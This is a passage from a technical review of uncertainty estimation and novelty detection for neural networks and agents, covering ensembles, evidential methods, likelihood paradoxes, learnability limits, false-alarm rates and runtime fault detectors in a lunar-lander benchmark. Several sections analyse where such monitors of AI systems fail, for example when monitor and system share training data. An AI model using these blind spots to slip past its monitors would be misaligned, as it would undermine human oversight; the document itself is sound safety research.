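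Whether the drift leads to caution depends on what the network predicts. In one of their tests, a system earned 1 point for naming the right class out of ten, lost 4 for naming a wrong one, and got 0 for abstaining. For a network that learned to predict these rewards, the best constant prediction was $0.1 \times 1 - 0.9 \times 4 = -3.5$ for naming any class and 0 for abstaining. As the images became noisier, its predictions moved towards these values and it abstained more often. An ordinary classifier had no training examples in which abstaining was the right answer, and it almost never abstained. The two did about equally well on familiar images, but the reward predictor's advantage grew as the images became less familiar.

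In unfamiliar situations, an agent's value estimate could drift towards its average return in training, which would be less helpful as a warning. The average result in self-play is close to zero, so a Go program's estimate would drift towards the value it gives a balanced position. A CoinRun agent that nearly always reached the coin in training has a high average return, so its estimate would drift towards a reassuringly high value. These are extrapolations, since Kang and colleagues left reinforcement learning to future work.

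### Estimating what a network does not know

A single network's confidence combines uncertainty from randomness in the outcome with uncertainty from a lack of relevant training data, so researchers have developed ways to estimate the second kind separately. Most of these methods work because training data constrain a network's answers only for inputs similar to those data.

The most direct way to estimate epistemic uncertainty is to train an *ensemble* of several networks, often five, on the same data, each with different random starting weights and a different order of examples. The networks all learn to fit the training data, so their predictions agree there. Training doesn't force them to agree on other inputs, so disagreement there serves as a sign of epistemic uncertainty. The computation needed to train and run the networks grows in proportion to their number.

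*Dropout sampling* gets several answers from one network. Dropout is a training technique that switches off random units at each step so that the network does not rely too heavily on any of them. Developers normally turn dropout off after training. In dropout sampling, they leave it on, run the same input through the network many times with different units switched off, and measure the spread of the answers. Gillis and Trappenberg explain that this spread tends to be too small because the sampled networks are all variations on one solution, whereas separately trained networks can settle on quite different ones. The spread also depends on how many units developers switch off.

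An ordinary ensemble has a weakness of its own in reinforcement learning. If an agent has never yet received a reward, every member may learn to predict zero everywhere, and they will agree even about places the agent has never visited. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer addressed this in 2018 with *randomized prior functions*. Each member $i$ of the ensemble makes the prediction

$$Q_i(x) = f_i(x) + \beta\, p_i(x)$$

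where $p_i$ is a network with random weights that never change, $\beta$ sets its influence, and only $f_i$ learns. During training, $f_i$ learns to cancel out $p_i$ so that the sum fits the data. In an unfamiliar situation the cancellation fails. If one member's random network outputs +3 there and another's outputs −2, and the learned parts are equal, the two predictions differ by $5\beta$.

*Random network distillation*, which Burda and colleagues introduced in 2018, does without an ensemble. It uses a fixed network $g$ with random weights, whose outputs have no meaning, and trains a second network $\hat{g}$ to reproduce them in the situations the agent visits. The error

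$$\lVert \hat{g}(s) - g(s) \rVert^2$$

becomes small for situations like those already visited and tends to stay large for others. It measures how unfamiliar a situation is and contains no information about whether the agent's action or value estimate is right.

Reinforcement-learning agents have mostly used these quantities to explore during training. Burda and colleagues added the error to the agent's reward, so that reaching new places was rewarded. This greatly improved its play in Montezuma's Revenge, a video game with very rare rewards. In an earlier method by Osband and colleagues, an agent has several value estimates, picks one at random at the start of each game, and follows it to the end. Where the estimates disagree, the agent tries different plans in different games.

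Other agents use disagreement to be careful. Suppose five value networks estimate an untried action at 9, 3, 8, 2 and 8, and a familiar action at almost exactly 5 each. The estimates for the untried action have an average of 6 and a standard deviation of 2.9. An agent that adds the standard deviation to the average scores the untried action at 8.9 and tries it, which is useful when mistakes do little harm. An agent that subtracts the standard deviation scores it at 3.1 and stays with the familiar action. Subtracting disagreement is a common remedy for overrated actions in offline learning.

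A deployed agent could use the same numbers as an alarm. In a 2019 imitation learning method by Menda and colleagues, the learner acts only when its ensemble agrees and its action is close to the expert's. Otherwise, the expert acts. With an alarm based on random network distillation, training of $\hat{g}$ would have to stop at deployment, because otherwise the error would fall with every visit to a strange situation, even if the agent handled it no better.

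### Separating disagreement from hesitation

For an ensemble of classifiers, the usual way to separate the two kinds of uncertainty uses entropy. For a question with two answers, a forecast $p$ has the entropy

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

which is 1 bit at 50% and falls to 0 at complete certainty. With $M$ members and an average forecast $\bar{p}$, the total splits into two parts:

$$H(\bar{p}) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m) + \text{disagreement}$$

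The average entropy of the members' forecasts represents aleatoric uncertainty. The remainder, called *mutual information*, represents epistemic uncertainty and is zero when all the members give the same forecast.

| Members' forecasts | Total entropy | Average entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| All give 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Half give 99%, half give 1% | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| All give 99% | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

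The average forecast is 50% in the top two rows, so a monitor that used only the average could not tell a coin toss from confident networks that disagree sharply. The split distinguishes the two cases. But when all the members give 99%, the numbers are the same whether the members are right or wrong. An ensemble of Go programs that all misjudged a ring would produce the 99% row.

The measure can also understate disagreement. If half the members give an answer a probability of 70% and the other half give it 30%, the measured disagreement is only 0.12, because each member's own uncertainty accounts for most of the total. Gillis and Trappenberg describe alternatives that compare the members in pairs. One has no upper limit, so a single member that gives some answer a probability near zero can dominate the score. Another stays between 0 and 1 but responds less strongly to disagreement. They do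 not name a best measure for detecting unfamiliar inputs, because that depends on the ensemble and on how the data has changed.

Value estimates are numbers instead of choices between classes, and for them the split uses variances. If member $m$ predicts an average return $\mu_m$ with a variance $\sigma_m^2$, then

$$\text{total variance} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \sigma_m^2 + \frac{1}{M}\sum_m (\mu_m - \bar{\mu})^2$$

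Again, the left term represents chance and the right term disagreement. Many agents predict only the average return, so they have only the disagreement term.

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) argue in *Position* that splitting uncertainty into chance and ignorance systematically mislabels one kind of error. They trained ensembles of networks on points from a curve that oscillated steeply with almost no noise on the left, and was simple but noisy on the right. On the left, all the networks learned roughly the same overly smooth curve. Each treated the distance between its curve and the points as noise, so the estimate of chance was too high. Because the networks all made the same mistake, the estimate of ignorance was low where they were wrong.

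They also show that the members of an ensemble disagree less than they should. The members start with different random weights but learn from the same data, and another sample from the same source might have changed all their predictions. To measure the missing disagreement, they generated 20 datasets and trained 10 networks on each. These 200 networks varied more than a ten-member ensemble did, and every other method they tested also underestimated this variation. They recommend treating an estimate of epistemic uncertainty as a lower bound. By that reading, strong disagreement is a reason to stop, but agreement does not show that it is safe to continue.

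Hoarau proposes a test of whether an ensemble's members disagree by the right amount. The test considers all the inputs for which the members give a particular set of forecasts, and $q$ is the actual frequency of "yes" among those inputs. The ensemble passes if the variance of its forecasts equals their average squared distance from $q$. If half the members give 90% and half give 70%, the variance is 0.01. The average squared distance is also 0.01 if $q$ is 80%, but 0.10 if $q$ is 50%. The difference between the average squared distance and the variance is always the square of the gap between the average forecast and $q$. This gap is an error the members share, so it cannot be detected from their disagreement.

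Hoarau proves that if an ensemble passes this test, the disagreement among its members contains no information about the answer beyond the average forecast. The top two rows of the table would then have the same frequency of "yes", 50%. Disagreement would still matter for deciding whether to collect more data, but it would not improve the forecast.

### Tests under changed conditions

A 2019 study by Ovadia and colleagues was the standard comparison for years. They trained classifiers on images, text and records of ad clicks, then tested them on altered data. For images they used 16 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur, at five strengths each. The table gives the calibration error over these 80 conditions for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and ImageNet, a larger set with a thousand classes. The error reached or exceeded the upper-quartile figure in a quarter of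 the conditions.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Dropout sampling | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Temperature scaling worked well on familiar images and mild corruptions but lost much of its advantage on severe ones. On the advertising data, its probabilities under shift were worse than the uncorrected network's. Ensembles performed best overall under shift, and five members gave most of the benefit. Doubling the width of a single network did not help, so the ensembles' advantage did not come simply from their larger size.

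The ensemble did not always do best. On handwritten digits, a method that learns a probability distribution over the network's weights did best under severe changes, but it was difficult to train on larger problems. On the advertising data, dropout sampling did better than the ensemble when more than 60% of the entries were random.

Even the best method could be badly overconfident. In one test, the networks learned to recognise ten classes of bacteria from their DNA, then received sequences from those classes and 60 others. When the ensemble was at least 90% confident, it was right less than 65% of the time. Most methods were also highly confident about images of letters after training only on digits.

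This is compatible with the drift that Kang and colleagues found, because their result is about the direction in which predictions move, and calibration depends on how far they move. If accuracy falls from 95% to 50% while confidence falls from 95% to 80%, the network has become less confident, but it is now overconfident by 30 percentage points.

Recent reviews still rank ensembles near the top, with reservations. Gillis and Trappenberg treat ensembles as the benchmark for other methods, but most of the comparisons behind their ratings date from before 2025. They cite evidence that ensembles have less of an advantage over single networks once the single networks are properly calibrated, and they recommend comparing methods at equal computation. *Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities* also rates ensembles above dropout sampling, and *VOLTA* (2026) cites a 2022 comparison in which ensembles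 separated the two kinds of uncertainty best. Both papers base these claims on older experiments, so they add little independent support.

Ensembles designed to use fewer computing resources have performed worse. In *BatchEnsemble*, the members share most of their weights and differ only by small learned adjustments. Gillis and Trappenberg report a 2026 study by Zamyatin and colleagues in which the members behaved almost identically, and their disagreement was a poor indicator of unfamiliar inputs. They also cite Kirsch (2025), who found that disagreement can collapse in very large models even when the members are nominally independent. If this holds widely, ensembles would become less informative as networks grow.

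Hoarau's own experiments ranked the methods differently. On a simplified version of CIFAR-10, dropout sampling and a close relative of it did better than ensembles on the test described above, which measures whether the amount of disagreement matches the actual error. The task was easy and all the data were familiar, so this does not contradict the results under shift, but it does mean that "the best uncertainty estimate" has no single meaning. None of these comparisons covered agents, whose mistakes affect their later inputs.

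### Single networks that estimate their own ignorance

Running five networks takes a lot of computation for an agent that must act many times a second. *Evidential* methods are designed to estimate both kinds of uncertainty from one pass through one network. The network outputs an imaginary count for each class instead of a probability, as if it had seen that many examples of the class in the same situation. With two classes, counts of 50 and 50 give each class a 50% chance, as do counts of 1 and 1, but the larger counts mean that the network has plenty of evidence for those odds, while the smaller ones mean that it has hardly any.

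The difficulty is that the training data contain answers but never the right amount of uncertainty. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, worked out what several popular versions learn if training succeeds perfectly. For an input whose true class probabilities are $\eta_1, \dots, \eta_K$, the ideal count for class $k$ is

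$$\alpha_k = 1 + \nu\,\eta_k$$

where $\nu$ is a constant that the developer sets before training. With $\nu = 10$ and true probabilities of 70% and 30%, the counts are 8 and 4. They are the same for a network that learned from a thousand examples and one that learned from a billion. The number that should represent the amount of evidence therefore reflects a setting, and the uncertainty never disappears however much data the network sees.

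Without the part of the error measure that keeps the counts spread out, the problem is reversed, and the best solution is complete certainty about a single set of probabilities, according to proofs cited in *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026). Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) reach a similar conclusion for a wider class of methods, including ones that predict quantities, in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* They argue that these methods do not represent epistemic uncertainty faithfully, and that the resulting numbers are meaningful at most for comparing one input with another.

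A relative score can still be useful. Evidential methods have done well at detecting unfamiliar inputs, and Shen and colleagues accept this, but they argue that the methods work as detectors despite their poor uncertainty estimates. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* likewise uses the approach as a heuristic, and stops training early to keep the network from becoming completely certain. It is less clear how well these methods perform in new conditions. Gillis and Trappenberg note that the basic version tends to be overconfident on inputs far from the training data, and *Density-Informed Pseudo-Counts for Calibrated Evidential Deep Learning* (2026) says that the methods' behaviour under shift is still poorly understood. As a remedy, it proposes separately estimating how common an input was in training.

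Shen and colleagues instead suggest bringing back the ensemble. They train several models on random resamples of the data, then teach a single evidential network to reproduce the variation among them. The finished network is fast, and its uncertainty reflects how much the answer depends on the training data. But training again requires the extra computation of an ensemble, and the network also copies any errors the models share.

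## Why an unusual input and a wrong output are different things to detect

Confidence scores and ensembles measure uncertainty about a system's answer. Another approach is to measure how unusual the input is instead, which could give a warning even when every member of an ensemble makes the same mistake. But a system can be right about an unusual input and wrong about an ordinary one, so even a perfect detector of unusual inputs could flag correct answers and miss errors.

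### Distance and density

The two main novelty scores measure an input's distance from the training data and estimate how probable such an input was in training.

How far an input is from familiar ones depends on whether one compares raw pixels or the features a network has learned. Shifting a photograph by one pixel changes many pixel values but not what the photograph shows. Conversely, an input can be close to familiar ones in its pixels but far from them in its features, as Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues point out in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021). Detectors therefore often compare features, usually the numbers in a classifier's last layer before the logits, where familiar inputs of each class form a cluster.

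Let $e(x)$ be the features of input $x$, $\mu_c$ the average features of class $c$, and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix, which describes how much the features vary and how they vary together. The squared *Mahalanobis distance* to the nearest cluster is

$$d(x) = \min_c\,(e(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(e(x)-\mu_c)$$

Suppose two unrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 10. If an input is 5 away from the average on both, the first feature contributes 25 to the total and the second only 0.25, so the same deviation counts for more in a feature that varies less.

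To estimate probability instead, developers train a *generative model*, which learns the distribution of the inputs themselves. In a *normalizing flow*, a network $f$ turns an image reversibly into a list of numbers that should follow a simple bell curve. The model's density at $x$ is then

$$\log p(x) = \log p_Z(f(x)) + \log\left|\det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|$$

where $p_Z$ is the bell curve and the last term corrects for how much $f$ stretches the space around $x$. Training raises the density of the training images. The total probability is always 1, so one would expect the density of other images to be low.

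### High likelihood for the wrong images

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested this expectation with a flow called Glow. They trained one model on Fashion-MNIST, a set of pictures of clothes, and another on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs of animals and vehicles. The table gives the average negative log-likelihood in bits, divided by the number of values in an image, so a lower figure means a higher likelihood.

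| Training images | Test images | Bits per value |
|---|---|---|
| Clothes | New pictures of clothes | 2.96 |
| Clothes | Handwritten digits | 1.83 |
| CIFAR-10 | New CIFAR-10 photographs | 3.46 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers (SVHN) | 2.39 |

Both models gave higher likelihoods to images of a kind they had never trained on. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the difference of about 1.07 bits per value adds up to roughly 3,300 bits per image. Two other types of generative model showed the same pattern. Kim and Yoon (2026) report in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* that the likelihood was much worse than guessing as a detector, with an AUROC below 0.1.

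Reversing the score would not solve the problem, because only some unfamiliar images score too high. A model trained on house numbers, for example, did not give CIFAR-10 photographs a higher likelihood than house numbers. The unfamiliar images that score too high are the simpler ones, and images of a single colour scored highest.

Nalisnick and colleagues attribute this to the spread of the data. House numbers have roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 photographs but vary less, so they lie nearer the middle of the distribution, where the density is higher. Lowering an image's contrast raised its likelihood, as this explanation predicts. Their derivation relies on a rough approximation and a simplified version of Glow.

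The middle of a distribution can have a high density and still contain almost none of the data. The probability of a region is its density multiplied by its volume, and when there are many values, the middle has far less volume than the space farther out. If 3,072 independent values each follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the density is highest where every value is zero, but nearly every sample lies about 55 units from that point.

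*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) uses this distinction to explain why a model that gives house numbers a high density never generates any. Simple images can vary in fewer independent ways than complex ones, so the model can assign them a high density within a negligible volume. The paper's detector uses the trained model to estimate the number of independent ways an image can vary, called its *local intrinsic dimension*. It accepts an image as familiar only if both its likelihood and its local dimension are high. The detector matched or beat the best earlier ones built on the same models.

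Even a perfect model can rank the two kinds of data in the wrong order. Kim and Yoon start from a formula that Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem published in 2022. Let $P$ be the distribution of familiar data, $Q$ that of unfamiliar data, and $P_\theta$ the model. The average log-likelihood of familiar data minus that of unfamiliar data is

$$D(Q\,\|\,P_\theta) - D(P\,\|\,P_\theta) + H(Q) - H(P)$$

Here $D$ measures how badly the model fits a distribution, and the entropy $H$ measures how spread out the distribution is. Suppose the familiar and unfamiliar data follow bell curves with the same centre but standard deviations of 1 and 0.5, and the model fits the familiar data perfectly. The difference is then $0.318 - 0 - 0.693 = -0.375$, so the unfamiliar data score higher on average.

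Kim and Yoon found that adding a little random noise to the house numbers, which raises their entropy, corrected the ranking. A real detector cannot add noise to only the unfamiliar images, because it has not yet identified them. Their method therefore uses a separate network, trained on a large image collection, to measure how much each image differs from the training images, and adds more noise to those that differ more. The method worked about as well when they discarded the image and gave the flow only the noise, so the information about novelty must have come from the distance measure that set the noise level.

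The preference for simple images extends beyond flows. Lu, Hao and Chen (2026), in *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, found it in several kinds of network, and also among test images from a single dataset. When they trained two models on one complex photograph each, the resulting rankings of the CIFAR-10 test images correlated at 0.84 to 0.96 with the rankings after training on the full dataset, where 1 would mean the same order. A score that depends so little on the training data is a poor measure of how much an input differs from them. Lu and colleagues do not claim to explain why networks have this preference.

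### What no detector can learn in general

A better score might avoid these problems, but any method is limited in what it can learn from familiar data alone. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues worked out when detection is possible in principle. The learner receives only familiar examples and must produce a rule that classifies familiar inputs correctly and flags all others, without knowing how common the others will be. They call the task learnable if, as the number of examples grows, the rule's error approaches the lowest that rules of its type can achieve. This must happen at a guaranteed rate for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar distributions under consideration.

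A learner trained only on normal data cannot always find the best rule for detecting faults. Suppose a working sensor reads between 0 and 100, and a broken one might also read 60. The best rule for a reading of 60 depends on how often faults produce it, which the learner cannot work out from records of normal operation because they are the same whether faults produce that reading often or never.

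Detection can fail even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, explain that any finite set of examples leaves gaps, and an input in a gap could be unfamiliar or just a familiar one that has not come up yet. Flagging every input in the gaps raises too many false alarms, while accepting them all may miss every unfamiliar input. If a share $\alpha$ of inputs is unfamiliar, no method can guarantee an error rate below $\alpha(1-\alpha)$ across all cases without overlap. When $\alpha$ is 10%, that limit is 9%, compared with a 10% error rate for a detector that never raises an alarm.

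Further restrictions make detection learnable. If every unfamiliar input is more than a known distance $\tau$ from every possible familiar one, a detector can accept whatever lies within $\tau$ of a training example and flag the rest. It never misses an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms become rarer with more training examples. If the familiar data also lie within a known range, we can calculate in advance how many examples are enough. Garov and Chaudhuri prove similar results when the familiar and unfamiliar distributions don't overlap and the density of one of them changes only gradually. They suggest that detectors work in practice because real data often have such properties.

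Fang and colleagues also prove that a large enough network can learn the task if there is no overlap and the number of possible inputs is finite. A Go board allows a finite number of arrangements of stones, but that number is about $10^{172}$, so a guarantee that depends on ever more examples has little practical value. A Go program also cannot rely on a wide gap between harmless and dangerous positions, because swapping a single stone can break a ring.

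### Whether common detectors answer the right question

These theorems leave open how well existing detectors work on ordinary data. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that these detectors have a basic flaw, because their scores don't show whether an input comes from a different distribution. A distance score shows whether the input has unusual features, and a confidence score shows whether the classifier is uncertain which of its learned classes the input belongs to.

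A classifier learns only the features that help it separate its own classes. Li and colleagues trained one on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. Its training had not required it to tell cats from dogs, so their features overlapped heavily, and using the Mahalanobis distance to detect the dogs gave an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. Even when the network has learned a useful feature, the distance also includes many irrelevant ones. On larger image sets, keeping only the most informative combinations of features raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But choosing those combinations required examples of the unfamiliar images, and the best ones for one set made detection worse on others.

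Confidence scores mix doubt about which label is right with doubt about whether the input is familiar. A classifier may give a low score to a familiar photograph because it shows several objects, while an unfamiliar texture may score high because it strongly resembles one class. Li and colleagues tested 14 networks, setting the threshold so that 5% of familiar images were wrongly flagged as unfamiliar. On average, the confidence scores then missed more than 60% of the unfamiliar images.

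Estimating density does not answer their question either. Let $\pi$ be the share of unfamiliar inputs, and $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$ the densities of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. By Bayes' rule, the probability that $x$ is unfamiliar is

$$P(\text{OOD} \mid x) = \frac{\pi\,p_{\text{out}}(x)}{\pi\,p_{\text{out}}(x) + (1-\pi)\,p_{\text{in}}(x)}$$

A generative model estimates only $p_{\text{in}}$, the distribution of familiar data. Li and colleagues give an example in which a worse model of the familiar data is a better detector. Familiar values follow a bell curve centred on 0, and unfamiliar values follow one of the same width centred on 2. The correct model flags very low values as well as high ones, and its AUROC is 0.86. A model centred far to the left flags only high values and reaches 0.92.

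An indirect signal may still be useful. Kang and colleagues found that predictions tend to become more cautious as inputs become less familiar. Li and colleagues accept that the usual methods sometimes do reasonably well on benchmarks. They also find that training on many more classes generally helps, although even the features of the largest network they tested could not fully separate familiar images from a difficult unfamiliar set.

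One argument against ensembles is that epistemic uncertainty shrinks towards zero as familiar data accumulate, even though unfamiliar inputs still exist. But the supporting demonstration retrains only the last layer of a network, which enough data can determine completely. A full network has more freedom, so even unlimited photographs of cats and trucks might not determine its output for a dog.

Finally, a user may care more about wrong answers than about novelty. If a classifier has low confidence in its label for a familiar photograph of several objects, flagging the photograph is a mistake for a novelty detector but reasonable for an error detector. The missed images still count as failures of error detection, because the networks labeled them with high confidence even though they belonged to none of the classes the networks had learned, which made any label wrong.

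### The argument from shared data

There is a more general argument that a system cannot detect its own blind spots:

1. The monitor learns from the same data as the system.
2. The system's errors occur where those data are missing or misleading.
3. The monitor therefore has no evidence of the errors.

Systems also make mistakes in familiar situations, where a monitor may have plenty of evidence, so the claim about where errors occur is too broad. It fits blind spots better, but missing data and misleading data cause different problems. KataGo's training games had hardly any large rings, whereas the CoinRun agents trained on plenty of levels with coins, but the coin was always at the right-hand end. A monitor that learned to predict reward from those levels could just as easily have learned to expect it at the right-hand end as at the coin.

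A monitor can recognise an unfamiliar situation without knowing the right answer. If it had seen only levels with the coin at the far right, it might flag a coin in the middle as unusual, which would be some evidence that the agent could fail. But it would raise the same alarm for an agent that had learned the right goal and was about to collect the coin. Estimating the probability of error from novelty requires knowing how often the system fails in unfamiliar situations, and ordinary training data do not contain that information.

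Developers can collect unusual examples for training, but these may not resemble the ones that come up later. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". The network then detected bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but it often failed to detect hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

Another objection is that extra computation can reveal what a single pass through a network misses. Kamkari and colleagues calculate local dimension from the same trained model that produces the misleading likelihood, without further data. Leela's value head similarly contained evidence against many of its policy's mistakes. Tree search also applies the exact rules of the game, which do not depend on what the network has learned. But no amount of computation can supply a missing fact. A program cannot determine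 from the CoinRun training levels alone whether the designers wanted the coin or the right-hand wall.

Training the monitor separately may not help either. Nalisnick and colleagues trained five Glow models from different random weights and averaged their likelihoods, but images of house numbers still scored higher than the CIFAR-10 training images. Models with different designs can also agree. In a comparison by Lu and colleagues, the rankings from a diffusion model and a model that predicts images pixel by pixel had a correlation of 0.89, even though the diffusion model was trained on a different image collection. Only the DINOv2 network produced a ranking almost unrelated to most of the others. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the low resolution of the test images, so the disagreement is not evidence that its ranking is better.

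Separate training does not remove errors that come from the data or from a tendency that networks share, such as the way independently built Go programs misjudge rings. The argument is therefore strongest when the training data point to the wrong answer and the monitor has no other source of information. It is weaker when developers give the monitor another source, such as the rules of a game, a different sensor, or examples of past failures.

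Familiar parts in a new arrangement are the hardest case because they make both novelty scores less reliable. Each part looks normal, and a feature-based distance can be small if training never required the network to represent how the parts fit together. Even when the network does represent the arrangement, a distance score may miss it. Breaking a ring changed two sets of numbers in one of KataGo's layers, but a distance score would combine them with many others that vary for harmless reasons.

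Rarity alone may change a density score too little to be noticed. Suppose a kind of arrangement occurs in one Go game in a thousand, and such positions are otherwise as varied as any others. A perfect density model would make them a thousand times less likely, which lowers the score by only 10 bits. By comparison, the scores for house numbers and photographs differed by about 3,300 bits, mostly because of how simple the images were. If harmless variation in Go positions changes the score by even a few dozen bits, the rare arrangement will not stand out.

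### False alarms when failures are rare

Even a detector that separates failures well from other situations can be wrong most of the time it raises an alarm. Suppose 1 situation in 1,000 leads to failure, and a detector catches 95% of failures but also raises an alarm in 5% of the other situations. Out of 100,000 situations, 100 lead to failure and the detector catches 95 of them. It also raises 4,995 false alarms among the other 99,900. The share of alarms that are right is

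$$\frac{95}{95 + 4{,}995} \approx 1.9\%$$

The table shows how this share depends on the other numbers, for a detector that always catches 95% of failures.

| Situations that lead to failure | False-alarm rate | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 5% | 68% |
| 1 in 100 | 5% | 16% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 1.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 8.7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 49% |

AUROC does not reveal the problem, because it compares a random abnormal case with a random normal case, however rare abnormal cases are. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with these error rates has an AUROC of 0.99. Fang and colleagues note that researchers use such measures partly because nobody knows in advance how common unfamiliar inputs will be. The confidence scores that Li and colleagues tested caught fewer than 40% of unfamiliar images at the same false-alarm rate. If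 those scores detected failures equally well, and failures occurred once in 1,000 situations, fewer than 1% of the alarms would be correct.

A perfect novelty detector could be just as bad at predicting failure. Suppose 5,000 out of 100,000 situations are unusual, and 100 of those lead to failure, with no failures elsewhere. The detector would flag all 5,000 unusual situations, but only 2% of them would lead to failure.

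Such an alarm is still informative because it raises the estimated probability of failure from 0.1% to 1.9%. Stopping at every alarm is worthwhile if stopping prevents the failure and a failure is more than about 53 times as bad as an unnecessary stop.

Requiring two detectors to agree would help if their errors were independent. Both would flag about 90 of the 100 failures, and they would agree on only about 250 false alarms, so 27% of their joint alarms would be correct. But detectors that learned from the same data may flag the same unusual but harmless inputs. If their alarms always coincided, the share of correct alarms would stay at 1.9%.

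## Detecting changed conditions while an agent is running

An image classifier that mistakes a dog for a cat normally gets no sign of its error. An agent's mistakes can lead it into unfamiliar situations, but a monitor can compare the result of each action with a forecast. For example, if a car turns its wheels on ice and keeps going straight, every camera image may look ordinary, but the car isn't moving as any model of its behavior on a dry road would predict.

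### Forecasting the next state

A *prediction-error detector* makes a forecast at every step and raises an alarm when the errors are unusually large. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, recommend a version that needs only one small network. Developers first record the agent in normal conditions. They then train the network $f$ to predict how the state $s_t$, a list of numbers such as positions and speeds, will change after the action $a_t$. The forecast error is

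$$e_t = (s_{t+1} - s_t) - f(s_t, a_t)$$

Some quantities are harder to predict than others, so the detector weighs each error against the errors that are usual for that quantity. It treats normal errors as following a bell curve with covariance $\Sigma$, and its measure of surprise is the negative log-likelihood of what happened:

$$u_t = \tfrac{1}{2}\, e_t^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} e_t + \text{constant}$$

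This is the Mahalanobis distance again, applied to forecast errors instead of features. Surprise also varies over a normal run. A spacecraft's movement, for example, is harder to predict when its legs touch the ground. The detector therefore compares $u_t$ with the average $\mu(t)$ and standard deviation $\sigma(t)$ of the surprise at the same step of normal runs, then averages the result over the last $L$ steps:

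$$z_t = \frac{|u_t - \mu(t)|}{\sigma(t)}, \qquad S_t = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=0}^{L-1} z_{t-j}$$

It raises an alarm when $S_t$ reaches a threshold. In the tests, this threshold was the 95th percentile of scores from separate normal runs.

Suppose forecasts of a lander's height are usually off by about 2 cm, and one forecast is off by 6 cm. Leaving out the constant, the surprise is $3^2/2 = 4.5$. If surprise normally averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.71, then $z_t$ is about 5.6. With $L = 20$, one such step raises the average only from about 0.7 to 0.9, which could easily be chance. Twenty such steps in a row would raise it to 5.6.

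A fault that adds only a little error at each step may never push a short average over the threshold. The *cumulative-sum test*, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, keeps a running total instead:

$$g_t = \max(0,\; g_{t-1} + x_t - \nu - k)$$

Here $x_t$ is the monitored quantity, such as the forecast error, $\nu$ is its normal average, and $k$ is a small allowance for chance. In normal conditions the total tends to fall by $k$ per step and keeps returning to zero. If $\nu$ is 1, $k$ is 0.25, and a worn joint raises the average error to 1.5, the total rises by about 0.25 per step and reaches an alarm level of 5 after about 20 steps, even if no single error stands out. A larger $k$ gives fewer false alarms, but the test misses drifts smaller than $k$.

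### Nine faults in a lunar lander

Mittag and colleagues compared eight detectors in OOD-RL-Bench, published in July 2026, using LunarLander, a simulation in which an agent fires engines to land a spacecraft. The agent receives eight numbers, including the spacecraft's position, speed and tilt. It had learned to land well, and its training stopped before the tests. Each run lasted up to 500 steps. The detectors learned from 30 normal runs and were then tested on 20 runs for each fault, with the fault present from step 166 onwards.

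Five of the faults altered the recorded observations after the run ended. The other four acted during the run, so the agent responded to them and its later states changed too. For each fault, the table gives the best detector's AUROC, which is the chance that it scored a random faulty step above a random normal one. The delay is the average number of steps before that detector's alarm went off. A delay of 334 steps means the alarm never went off.

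| Fault | Best detector | AUROC | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise in every reading | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0.1 |
| Some readings replaced by zero | Time-series features | 0.998 | 0.9 |
| Some readings shuffled in time | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0 |
| All readings shifted and more spread out | Density | 0.997 | 0 |
| All movements enlarged | PEDM | 0.927 | 297 |
| Engine repeats an old command | Density | 0.919 | 45 |
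| Movements gradually enlarged | PEDM | 0.869 | 326 |
| Readings arrive late | PEDM | 0.697 | 323 |
| Movements enlarged only when the main engine fires | PEDM | 0.636 | 334 |

The time-series detector computes statistics such as the average and spread of recent readings. PEDM, a prediction-error detector that Haider and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses an ensemble of networks that each predict several possible next states. Its score is the distance from the actual next state to the closest prediction, so a high score means that every prediction was far off.

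The detectors found corrupted readings almost at once but struggled with late readings and the main-engine fault. A late reading is a real state from a few steps earlier, so it looks normal by itself. The main-engine fault is intermittent, and the movements between firings are normal. Larger faults were also easier to detect. PEDM's AUROC was 0.61 when all movements were 15% too large and 0.93 when they were 120% too large.

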